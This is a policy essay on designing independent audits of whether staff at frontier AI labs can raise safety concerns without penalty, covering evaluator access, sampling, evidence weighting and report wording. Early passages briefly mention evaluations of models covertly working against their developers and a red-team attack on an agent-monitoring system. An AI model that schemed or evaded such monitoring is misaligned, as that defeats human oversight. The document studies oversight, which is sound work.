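Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, trace embedded assessments to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't query the model involved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

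In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes what each will do.

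| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

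None of the four assessors is assigned to find out whether OpenAI's staff can raise concerns without penalty, though one might hear by chance about an employee who was punished.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can assess how a company operates and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Those commitments could include promises to whistleblowers, but no evaluator has announced a review of them. METR's first report under the new arrangement is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

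### Proposed standards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Proposals exist, but none binds the labs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. "Frontier AI Auditing", AVERI's framework, defines four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work.

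Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section that requires a published safety framework. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Neither requires asking staff whether they are afraid to raise concerns. A speak-up audit can borrow rules on access and independence from these measures, but its questions have to come from the surveys and inspections used elsewhere.

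### Mandate and payment

The audit should start with a written question, such as "In the past two years, did anyone lose out at this company because they raised a safety concern, and do staff keep concerns to themselves because they expect to lose out if they raise them?" The contract should say that "anyone" includes contractors and former staff.

Executives can commission an audit quickly and order managers to cooperate, but some of the complaints may be about the executives themselves. A board committee is a better client because it can act on findings about an executive. The committee may still be close to the chief executive, so the auditor needs the right to publish the results even if the committee objects.

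Vague audit scopes cause disputes later. Apollo had planned to study OpenAI's models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. By early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). A speak-up audit can avoid much of this if its contract states the number of interviews, the records it will cover and the dates.

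Someone also has to fund the audit. A lab that pays its auditor can reward leniency with more work, but few others have both the money and a reason to spend it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, although an assessor may still want a second contract.

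An auditor that declines a fee can still have other ties to the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization takes no payment but uses computing power, devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. METR receives model access and free usage from the companies it studies. A sensible compromise for a speak-up audit is for the company to pay the whole fee to a third party before work begins, with no refund if it dislikes the findings. The auditor should then accept no other work from the company for a few years.

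### Independence

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard may be hard to apply to Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. Whether Accenture is financially dependent on Anthropic will be determined by how much of its income comes from their partnership.

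Social ties between auditors and lab staff are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and few people can judge a frontier model.

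That defence is weaker for a speak-up audit, because interviewing staff about retaliation takes little knowledge of how models work. Employment investigators from outside the field could do the interviews, with one technical adviser to explain the concerns. An engineer might trust a fellow researcher more, but might also worry that the researcher knows their manager socially.

Companies have a fair interest in vetting outside auditors. Each Transluce employee in the pilot needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An unlimited veto would let a company exclude the interviewer it fears most, so an auditor studying whether staff can raise concerns should ask for written reasons for any rejection and a deadline for decisions. The auditor's staff should also agree to a cooling-off period before taking a job at the lab. OpenAI's protocols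 cover both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Access terms and the waiver

Embedded evaluators may come across sensitive information outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising their activity, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and limiting what they take off site. A speak-up audit should be easier for a lab to accept because it needs far less technical access. Auditors don't need model weights or source code, and an engineer can usually say that a concern is about "a safety test for an unreleased model" without giving the details.

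The auditor also needs to keep some information from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. In a speak-up audit, the auditor needs personnel files and the company wants to know who complained. The contract should therefore bar the company from asking who took part or searching its systems to find out.

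Staff need a confidentiality waiver before they can safely talk to an outside auditor. OpenAI's policy lets employees take concerns to regulators, but a private auditor isn't a regulator, so an employee who describes an unreleased model to an auditor may be breaching a confidentiality agreement. Koch notes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with outside evaluators. Staff who read about the dismissals will want written permission to talk, whatever the reasons for the dismissals were.

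The waiver could read:

*The company permits its current and former staff and contractors to tell the auditor what they know about safety concerns, and about how the company treated people who raised them. This applies despite anything in their employment, confidentiality or exit agreements. They don't need to ask or inform anyone at the company. The company will not investigate or penalise anyone for an honest answer. This permission excludes model weights, passwords and advice from the company's lawyers.*

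Someone with authority to bind the company should sign the document, and every employee should get a copy to keep. The exclusions protect the information a thief or a rival would most want. The company may also ask to exclude customer data, which is reasonable because few interviews would need it.

The waiver can't guarantee complete secrecy. A court might order the auditor to hand over notes, so interviewers should tell staff this at the start and record as few names as they can. The waiver also can't release staff from duties they owe to someone else, such as a government client.

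### The staff list

The auditor should draw the sample from the payroll and add contractors from invoices or building-access records. A company may prefer to supply a list of people who work on safety, because they are the most likely to have something useful to say. It may also worry that a complete list of its researchers would interest recruiters and spies. The auditor can address this second concern by drawing the sample on an isolated computer in the company's office and leaving with only the selected names.

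The auditor also needs to check the staff list. Its total should match the payroll department's headcount, and the auditor can look up 20 people named on the lab's recent papers. If any of them still work at the lab but aren't listed, the company needs to explain why.

### How many people to interview

Suppose a lab has penalised 5% of its staff for raising concerns. The chance that a random interview misses all of them is 95%, so the chance that 60 interviews miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of interviewing at least one. If *p* is the share penalised, *t* the share of those people who would tell the auditor, and *n* the number of interviews:

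chance of hearing from at least one = 1 − (1 − *p* × *t*)ⁿ

If only half would tell, *p* × *t* is 2.5% and the chance falls to 78%. Restoring it to 95% takes about 119 interviews.

| Share penalised and willing to say so | Chance of hearing from one in 60 interviews | Interviews needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

A penalised employee who refuses an interview lowers *t* as much as one who keeps quiet during it. If 70% of penalised staff agree to an interview and 70% of those tell the truth, *t* is 49%. The auditor should count people who refuse and never replace them with more willing colleagues without reporting it.

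If an auditor interviews 60 staff and none reports being penalised for raising a safety concern, the auditor can't conclude that nobody at the lab was. Up to about 5% of staff could still have been penalised, even if everyone affected would tell the auditor. If only half would, the limit rises to about 10%, or nearly 100 people in a lab of 1,000.

Five per cent of all staff is also a lot when few staff report concerns. At Lab A, only 40 of the 1,000 employees did. If the lab penalised ten of them, that would be a quarter of those who reported but only 1% of staff, and 60 random interviews would probably miss all ten. The auditor should therefore also try to interview everyone known to have reported a concern.

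Inviting only the 40 reporters would identify them to any manager who noticed the invitations. If the auditor also invites 60 other staff at random, an invited person has a 40% chance of being a reporter, and with 160 others the chance drops to 20%. The auditor has to keep the two groups' results separate. If all ten penalised reporters speak to the auditor and none of the 60 others was penalised, pooling the groups gives a penalty rate of 10%, ten times the true rate for the lab.

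### Why a company-chosen list voids the calculation

The formula only works if every employee has the same chance of selection. Suppose Lab A has penalised 50 of its 1,000 staff and offers the auditor a list of 200 people to choose from. If only one of the 50 is on the list, a random sample of 60 from it has a 30% chance of including that person. If none of them is on the list, the auditor has no chance of interviewing a penalised employee, even by interviewing all 200. The formula would give 95% for a sample of 60 in either case.

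If the company supplies the list of interviewees, the auditor can't correct for bias in it without knowing how many penalised people the company left out. Even an honest company can leave them out. For example, a list of everyone working on a model omits people whom managers removed from that project, and removal is one of the penalties the auditor is looking for. Interviews from such a list can still explain how a team works, but they aren't reliable evidence about the rest of the staff.

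### Private interviews

OpenAI's announcement says that assessors can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work they are examining. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's terms, if a staff member whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

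This rule has some merit for a technical assessment because it limits leaks from unrelated projects and steers assessors to people who know the answer. But it would invalidate a speak-up audit, because the person who most needs privacy would have to tell the company they wanted to talk.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose any refusal to confirm and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule should keep a researcher's offhand mistake out of a public report. But it could also mean that an auditor studying whether staff can raise concerns without penalty needs the company's confirmation to report, for example, that 12 of 60 interviewees said they had been penalised.

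Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and she objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly walk back. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

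OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides can be right, because the access may be deep for the tests OpenAI has agreed to and still be useless for learning what staff are afraid to say.

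The auditor should interview staff away from the office or by video on a personal device, with no manager or company lawyer present. Staff should arrange the time directly with the auditor, so that no calendar entry reveals the interview. The auditor can use the survey questions proposed earlier and then ask for dates and documents. The company can't correct misunderstandings during the interview, but it can do so when it replies to the draft report.

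Access to Slack can show an auditor how a manager reacted to a warning at the time, without relying on anyone's memory. But Slack also contains trade secrets and private conversations, and staff who know that an auditor reads everything may become more guarded. If the person who raised a concern consents, searching for messages about it from the weeks before and after they raised it would be enough in most cases.

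### A contact route the company can't see

An auditor who interviews only 60 of 1,000 employees should also give every employee a way to get in touch directly, through a phone number or encrypted app that the company doesn't run. The auditor should advertise the number or app to all staff and tell them to use a personal device.

Companies may reasonably worry that the route for contacting the auditor could become a channel for leaks or attract impostors and people with a grudge. The auditor can privately confirm that callers are on the staff list, refuse material that the waiver excludes, and check their accounts against records. Callers' answers can reveal cases, but the auditor can't include them in the random sample because people with complaints are more likely to call.

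### Former staff

Interviews drawn from the current payroll miss employees who have been dismissed, and the people who suffered the worst penalties are the most likely to be missing. If 20 of the 50 people Lab A penalised have left and been replaced, only 3% of current staff have been penalised, and the chance that 60 random interviews include at least one of them falls from 95% to 84%.

The auditor should ask for the names of everyone who left in the past two or three years and contact a random sample, plus all those known to have raised a concern. Former staff have less to lose than current staff, provided that the waiver covers their exit agreements. The company can fairly object that some of them are bitter or are suing it, so the auditor should report their answers separately and check serious allegations against the files.

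### Records

The auditor needs the concern log, pay and rating histories, disciplinary files and records of who lost access to what. The company should suspend routine deletion of these records before it announces the audit. The auditor should then choose which files to review, because a company that picks ten "typical" cases can skew the findings, just as it can by picking the interviewees.

Personnel files contain medical and immigration details that are irrelevant to most cases. The company can remove these and let the auditor read the rest on site without taking copies. It can also withhold its lawyers' advice, as long as it lists what it is withholding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

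Transluce has a useful arrangement with OpenAI for handling access requests. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an audit of whether staff can raise safety concerns without penalty, readers would learn a good deal from a lab's refusal to show disciplinary files.

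### Right of reply

The company should see a draft of the audit report, because auditors make mistakes and a false accusation of retaliation could ruin a manager's career. How long it should get and how much it should see are still open questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give labs time to fix findings before publication. This is plainly right for security flaws, since publishing them before they are fixed would help attackers.

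A long review period before publication gives managers time to work out who talked to the auditor about retaliation. The lab could also give someone back a project the week before publication, then say that the finding is out of date. Two or three weeks is enough for the lab to correct factual errors. The draft it reviews should leave out details that could identify a source. The final report should describe conditions on the date the auditor found them and note any later remedy alongside.

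A manager accused of punishing someone should also get a chance to respond, but only if the person who complained agrees to be identified. Without that consent, the auditor can count the allegation in a reported total but shouldn't name the manager.

### Publication and redaction

Outside evaluators have gained some freedom to publish. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the terms themselves as confidential. A year later, Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

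The rules on redaction at OpenAI and Anthropic are broadly similar.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can have removed | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

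Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's safety committee will receive the complete report.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can redact evidence from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know they are taking a good deal on trust. In its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR said that, except where noted, no other redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

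Nearly everything in a speak-up audit is non-public, so a right to redact "non-public information" would let the company remove almost all of the report. The contract should limit redaction to trade secrets, security weaknesses and personal details. It should also list figures that the company can't remove, since they wouldn't help a competitor build a model. These include how many people the auditor invited, how many took part, how many described a penalty and how many of those cases the records supported.

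The company has a real interest in its reputation, but that isn't a reason to redact the report. If it disagrees with a conclusion, it can publish a response alongside the report. To protect staff, the auditor still has to leave out results for very small groups and any identifying details, even if the company doesn't object to including them.

### Watching for later penalties

A manager who suspects that someone spoke to the auditor may wait until the next pay review to punish them. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so an audit of similar length could end before any penalty appeared. The auditor should contact interviewees again after three, six and 12 months, and keep the private contact route open throughout.

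A year later, the company can also give the auditor a file of ratings, pay changes and departures for all staff. Because the file covers everyone, the company doesn't learn whose records the auditor is looking at. If 60 people took part and about three would normally leave within a year, seven departures would justify reading the case files. Fewer departures wouldn't show that the company had penalized no one.

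To follow up with interviewees, the auditor has to keep their names for a year. It should store the names separately from the interview notes, let anyone opt out of the follow-up, and delete the list when the year ends. The company should also pay for the follow-up in advance, since it may be reluctant to fund it after a critical report.

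## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Policy checks, staff surveys, records and interviews often give conflicting results. Averaging them is a mistake, because some methods give a favourable result at almost any company. It is better to look for an explanation that fits all the results, and then for a check that could prove it wrong.

### Common patterns

| Results | Likeliest reading | Next check |
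|---|---|---|
| Good survey scores, few reports | Managers settle concerns informally, or frightened staff gave safe answers | Pick serious faults from test records and count how many staff raised |
| Good scores, many reports | The channels work | Compare what happened to reporters and to similar colleagues |
| Poor scores, many reports | Staff still report, but expect harm or no action | Read the outcomes of recent cases and ask past reporters whether they would report again |
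| Poor scores, few reports | Staff are keeping quiet | Interview a random sample in private |
| A strong policy that staff don't know | The company wrote the policy for outsiders or never explained it | Ask random staff to show how they would report a concern |
| Staff feel safe but expect no action | Leaders listen politely and change nothing | Trace the last 20 concerns to a decision and a reply |
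| Good scores overall, poor ones in the safety team | The problem is local, in the team that sees the most risk | Ask that team about its manager and about executives separately |
| Clean records, but former staff describe penalties | The company pushed critics out, or only the angriest leavers are talking | Contact a random sample of leavers and read their files |

These readings are only starting points. Complaints to the US nuclear regulator rose sharply at both Quad Cities and St. Lucie in 2024, but inspectors found frightened operators only at St. Lucie. The first row most needs a further check, because its two readings are opposites and neither the survey nor the log can show which is correct.

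### How much a result should change the verdict

A result is strong evidence if it is much more likely at labs that silence their staff than at healthy labs, or the reverse. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 labs silence their staff and the other 700 are healthy. A survey would find no problem at 80% of the healthy labs, and at 40% of the labs that silence staff, because frightened staff skip the survey or give safe answers. The assessor then interviews staff the company has approved, and finds no problem at 95% of the healthy labs and 85% of the others.

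| Labs that fit the evidence so far | Staff silenced | Healthy | Chance that staff are silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Clean survey | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| Clean survey and clean interviews with approved staff | 102 | 532 | 16% |

The survey lowers the chance by 12 percentage points and the interviews by less than two, however many hours the interviews took. The same calculation in odds is:

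new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if staff are silenced ÷ chance of the result if the lab is healthy)

The survey halves the odds (0.4 ÷ 0.8), while the interviews multiply them by 0.89 (0.85 ÷ 0.95).

A bad result from the same interviews would matter far more. Approved staff describe penalties at 15% of the unhealthy labs and 5% of the healthy ones, so such a report would raise the chance that the lab is unhealthy from 18% to 39%. An assessor can therefore take complaints from approved staff seriously while giving their praise little weight.

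All of these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows what share of AI labs silence their staff, so the assessor should show the result for several starting points. Two clean results would lower a starting estimate of 10% to about 5%, and one of 60% to 40%. If a board would take the same action at either final figure, it doesn't need to settle the disagreement. The survey's value is also uncertain. If 70% of unhealthy labs could get a clean survey, a clean result would lower the estimate only from 30% to 27%. As with the survey's scoring rules, the assessor should write these estimates down before seeing any results.

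### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessor using the formula can multiply results together only if each one adds new information. Suppose the lab repeats its clean survey six months later, with the same operator and the same company laptops. Treating the second survey as independent would halve the odds again and lower the chance that the lab is unhealthy from 18% to 10%. But the 120 unhealthy labs that passed the first survey passed because their staff hid the truth, and most of those staff would hide it again. If 90% of these labs pass the second survey, along with 95% of the healthy ones, the chance falls only to 17%.

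The same bias can affect methods that look different. Surveys, interviews and hotline reports are all unreliable if staff believe the company can identify them. Checking test records or access logs adds more than another of these methods would, because it doesn't depend on staff being willing to speak up.

Sources that criticise the labs can overlap too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that AIWI supported its research on the quality of whistleblowing policies, and that the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks. An assessor who cites both the Institute's score and AIWI's criticism of the same policy is therefore citing two opinions that are not fully independent.

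Combining weak evidence can also hide its weakness. *Department of Energy* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how this happened at American nuclear weapons and clean-up sites, which contractors run for the department. In 2011 a federal safety board found a "chilled atmosphere" at a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State. The department then commissioned independent reviews at five other sites and told organisations at 12 sites to assess themselves.

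In February 2014 the department's oversight office warned that many of the self-assessments were unreliable. Some used leading questions, and one team thought a 25% response rate was good. Some staff took the survey on computers whose sign-on screen displayed a warning that the employer might monitor their activity. Three months later, the department published a combined report that mentioned the variable quality but left out the office's advice to be cautious. The department wrote that the self-assessments had "provided valuable insights".

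### What happens when scores carry rewards

When a manager's bonus or an agency's survival depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score without improving anything else. Most documented cases of this rest on weak or disputed evidence.

The clearest allegation of coached answers comes from Hanford. Officials there abandoned their first attempt at a 2012 staff survey after discovering that it could link people to their answers. During the second attempt, participants told an employee who had helped design the survey that managers were pressing staff to answer favourably. The consultant running the survey then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity, and gave officials a summary they found of little use. GAO heard about the pressure second-hand, so nobody knows how many managers applied it.

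Staff may also inflate scores to protect themselves. Government Executive's *Small Agency’s Employees Say They Felt Pressured to Report Improved Job Satisfaction* (2017) covers the US Chemical Safety Board, which had 43 employees. Its satisfaction score rose by 22 points in a year, with an 89% response rate. Two employees said they had felt pressure after a senior adviser told a staff meeting that Congress might abolish the agency if its scores stayed low. The board's chair denied trying to influence anyone and credited new staff, more frequent meetings and other improvements. With about 38 replies, about eight people changing their answers would produce that rise, so either account could be true.

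Pay can create the same pressure. In *Stop Employees from Asking for Good Ratings*, a writer for the survey company Qualtrics recounts a friend's story of a senior executive who told his direct reports to rate him higher because their scores were reducing his pay. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed, but it shows how easily a manager can coach staff on their answers.

The evidence that rewards suppress reports is weaker than people often assume. BP's Texas City refinery tied bonuses to low injury rates before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012), but this doesn't show that workers hid injuries or that the bonuses contributed to the explosion. In 2012, GAO found only two studies of whether safety rewards affect reporting, and neither found a relationship. Experts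 and industry officials still thought that rewarding low injury counts could discourage reports. Regulators may also give companies a reason to suppress reports. The US workplace safety agency uses employers' injury records to choose where to enforce the rules, as GAO notes, so a company that suppresses reports may get fewer inspections.

Each kind of gaming should leave a different trace.

| What people do | What the data may show | What else could explain it |
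|---|---|---|
| Managers coach answers | Scores jump on the rewarded questions but not on similar unrewarded ones, or in an outside survey | Managers worked hard on exactly what the company asked them to improve |
| Managers discourage reports | Minor reports fall while serious faults stay level | The company fixed the easy problems first |
| The company rewrites a question or lowers its pass mark | The improvement begins in the year of the change | The old question was faulty |
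| The company softens the summary | The summary is more positive than the results behind it | The author ran out of space |

Suppose staff at a lab report 90 minor and 10 serious faults one year, then 30 minor and 10 serious faults the next. Serious faults are harder to hide, so staff probably stopped reporting many of the minor ones. The assessor can test this by searching the monitoring logs for minor faults that nobody reported.

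### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Having someone outside the company run the survey is among the best-supported measures. The Department of Energy's independent reviews used consistent questions, usually got high response rates, and found problems. Many self-assessments overstated how openly staff could speak. The two methods covered mostly different organisations, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but GAO recommended that an independent third party develop and run the evaluations. *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, from the Center for Public Integrity, quotes Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the GAO investigation, as saying, "The contractor should not be assessing themselves." The department agreed with the recommendation, but GAO still lists it as partially addressed.

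Studies outside AI provide direct evidence for two other safeguards. Hard garbling raised reports of harassment in the Bangladeshi factory experiment, and searching hospital charts uncovered far more medication errors than staff had reported. Neither study tested whether its method still works when managers' pay depends on the result.

Removing survey scores and report counts from bonuses is sensible and has little downside, but given the two studies GAO found, it may not produce more reports. Some companies instead reward staff for reporting near misses. A lab that did this would have to watch for trivial reports filed to earn the reward. A lab could also reward managers for investigating concerns promptly and explaining their decisions, and have an outsider check a sample of cases.

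### One score, a profile or a pass mark

A single score is hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index, whistleblowing accounts for three of the four indicators in one of six equally weighted domains. If reviewers weighted those four indicators equally, a company that went from the worst possible whistleblowing record to an A would gain only about 0.5 points overall, which is less than the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The overall grade is therefore of little use to a reader who wants to know whether staff can speak up.

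Averaging also hides contradictions between a company's policy and its practice, which are what an assessor most needs to see. A middling score could come from a company that is mediocre at both, or from one with an excellent policy that managers ignore. The Index's reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their whistleblowing policies.

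A pass mark has a different weakness in that someone has to choose it. The contractor at Hanford's waste treatment plant drew positive conclusions when 63 to 74% of staff said they could raise concerns without fear. The Department of Energy's independent reviewers asked a similar question there, got 72 to 80%, and still marked the area "in need of attention". The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly complains that the nuclear regulator made the owners of troubled plants fix their safety cultures but did little about similar survey results from its own staff.

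When a lab's true figure is close to a threshold, chance can decide whether it passes. With a 70% pass mark and 300 randomly chosen respondents, a lab whose true figure is 68% would pass about one time in four, and a lab at 72% would fail about one time in five.

A profile is the better choice. It should give the silence rate, the main reasons for silence, the share of staff who can find a reporting channel, what happened to people who reported, and what the lab refused to show. It should include margins of error for its estimates and show results for safety teams separately. Assessors can also set a few minimum conditions. For example, no lab should get a favourable verdict if it chose the interviewees or failed to remedy a confirmed case of retaliation.

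Ranking companies makes sense only if the same operator asked the same questions of comparable samples, and the gaps exceed the margins of error. NHS trusts come close to meeting the first condition, but AI labs don't. The Index places Z.ai above Alibaba by 0.01 points. It also grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the company survey, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall reflects worse conduct rather than less disclosure. Ranking teams inside a lab would be worse, because it would give every manager a reason to coach answers.

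### How often to repeat it

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists annual, twice-yearly, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits as options. Different parts of a speak-up assessment suit different intervals. Someone independent can monitor the concern log continuously, and a short survey should follow within weeks of a dismissal like those at OpenAI. The full survey should normally be annual.

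Surveying more than once a year mostly adds noise. If 100 respondents have a concern each year and about 40% of them withhold it, that share has to change by about 14 percentage points from one year to the next before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Consecutive quarterly surveys that ask about the past 12 months would also overlap by nine months.

Repeating a survey can't make up for a poor method. The contractor at Hanford's waste treatment plant surveyed its staff every year from 2005 to 2009. The safety board began its investigation only after a former manager alleged in 2010 that the contractor had removed him for raising concerns.

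Wording errors can also make surveys harder to compare. In 2014 the department's reviewers asked workers at the plant whether management tolerated retaliation. In 2015 they accidentally asked the reverse, whether retaliation was *not* tolerated, on the same five-point scale. They had to flip the 2014 scores to compare the two years, and warned that workers might have understood the questions differently.

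### Wording the finding

An assessment may find no evidence of penalties after a thorough search or after hardly any search. The Index's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

The strength of the finding depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab has penalised 5% of its staff, and that a healthy lab gets a clean result 95% of the time.

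| Clean result from | Chance that the lab penalised 5% of staff |
|---|---|
| 60 private interviews with random staff, if everyone affected would tell | 2% |
| The same interviews, if half of those affected would tell | 9% |
| Interviews with company-approved staff | 28% |

Only the first comes close to evidence of no penalty, and even that means evidence that penalties are rare.

Accountants have standard forms for this distinction. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, separates reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether anything suggested a material error. The two conclusions usually begin "In our opinion…" and "Nothing has come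 to our attention…" respectively, according to *What can non-audit assurance do for your business?* by the accountancy firm AAB.

A speak-up audit can adapt these forms, as long as it also states what the work could have missed.

| What the auditor has | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Records and testimony that support three cases | "In our opinion, the company penalised at least three people for raising safety concerns." |
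| 300 private interviews with random staff, none describing a penalty | "If everyone affected would have told us, the company penalised no more than about 1% of current staff." |
| 60 such interviews, none describing a penalty | "Nothing came to our attention that suggests penalties. We could have missed penalties affecting 5% of current staff, or 10% if only half of those affected would have told us." |
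| Interviews only with people the company chose | "We can't draw a conclusion about penalties, because the company chose the interviewees." |

The last form is called a disclaimer. The IAASB requires auditors to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw when they can't obtain enough assurance and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be sufficient. If it is clear at the outset that the client's restrictions will lead to a disclaimer, auditors should normally refuse the job. If a lab lets an auditor interview only staff it has approved, the auditor should therefore object before signing the contract.

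The report also needs a separate finding on whether staff keep safety concerns to themselves. Operators at the St. Lucie plant were afraid to raise concerns, but a report that covered only penalties would have found no problem there.
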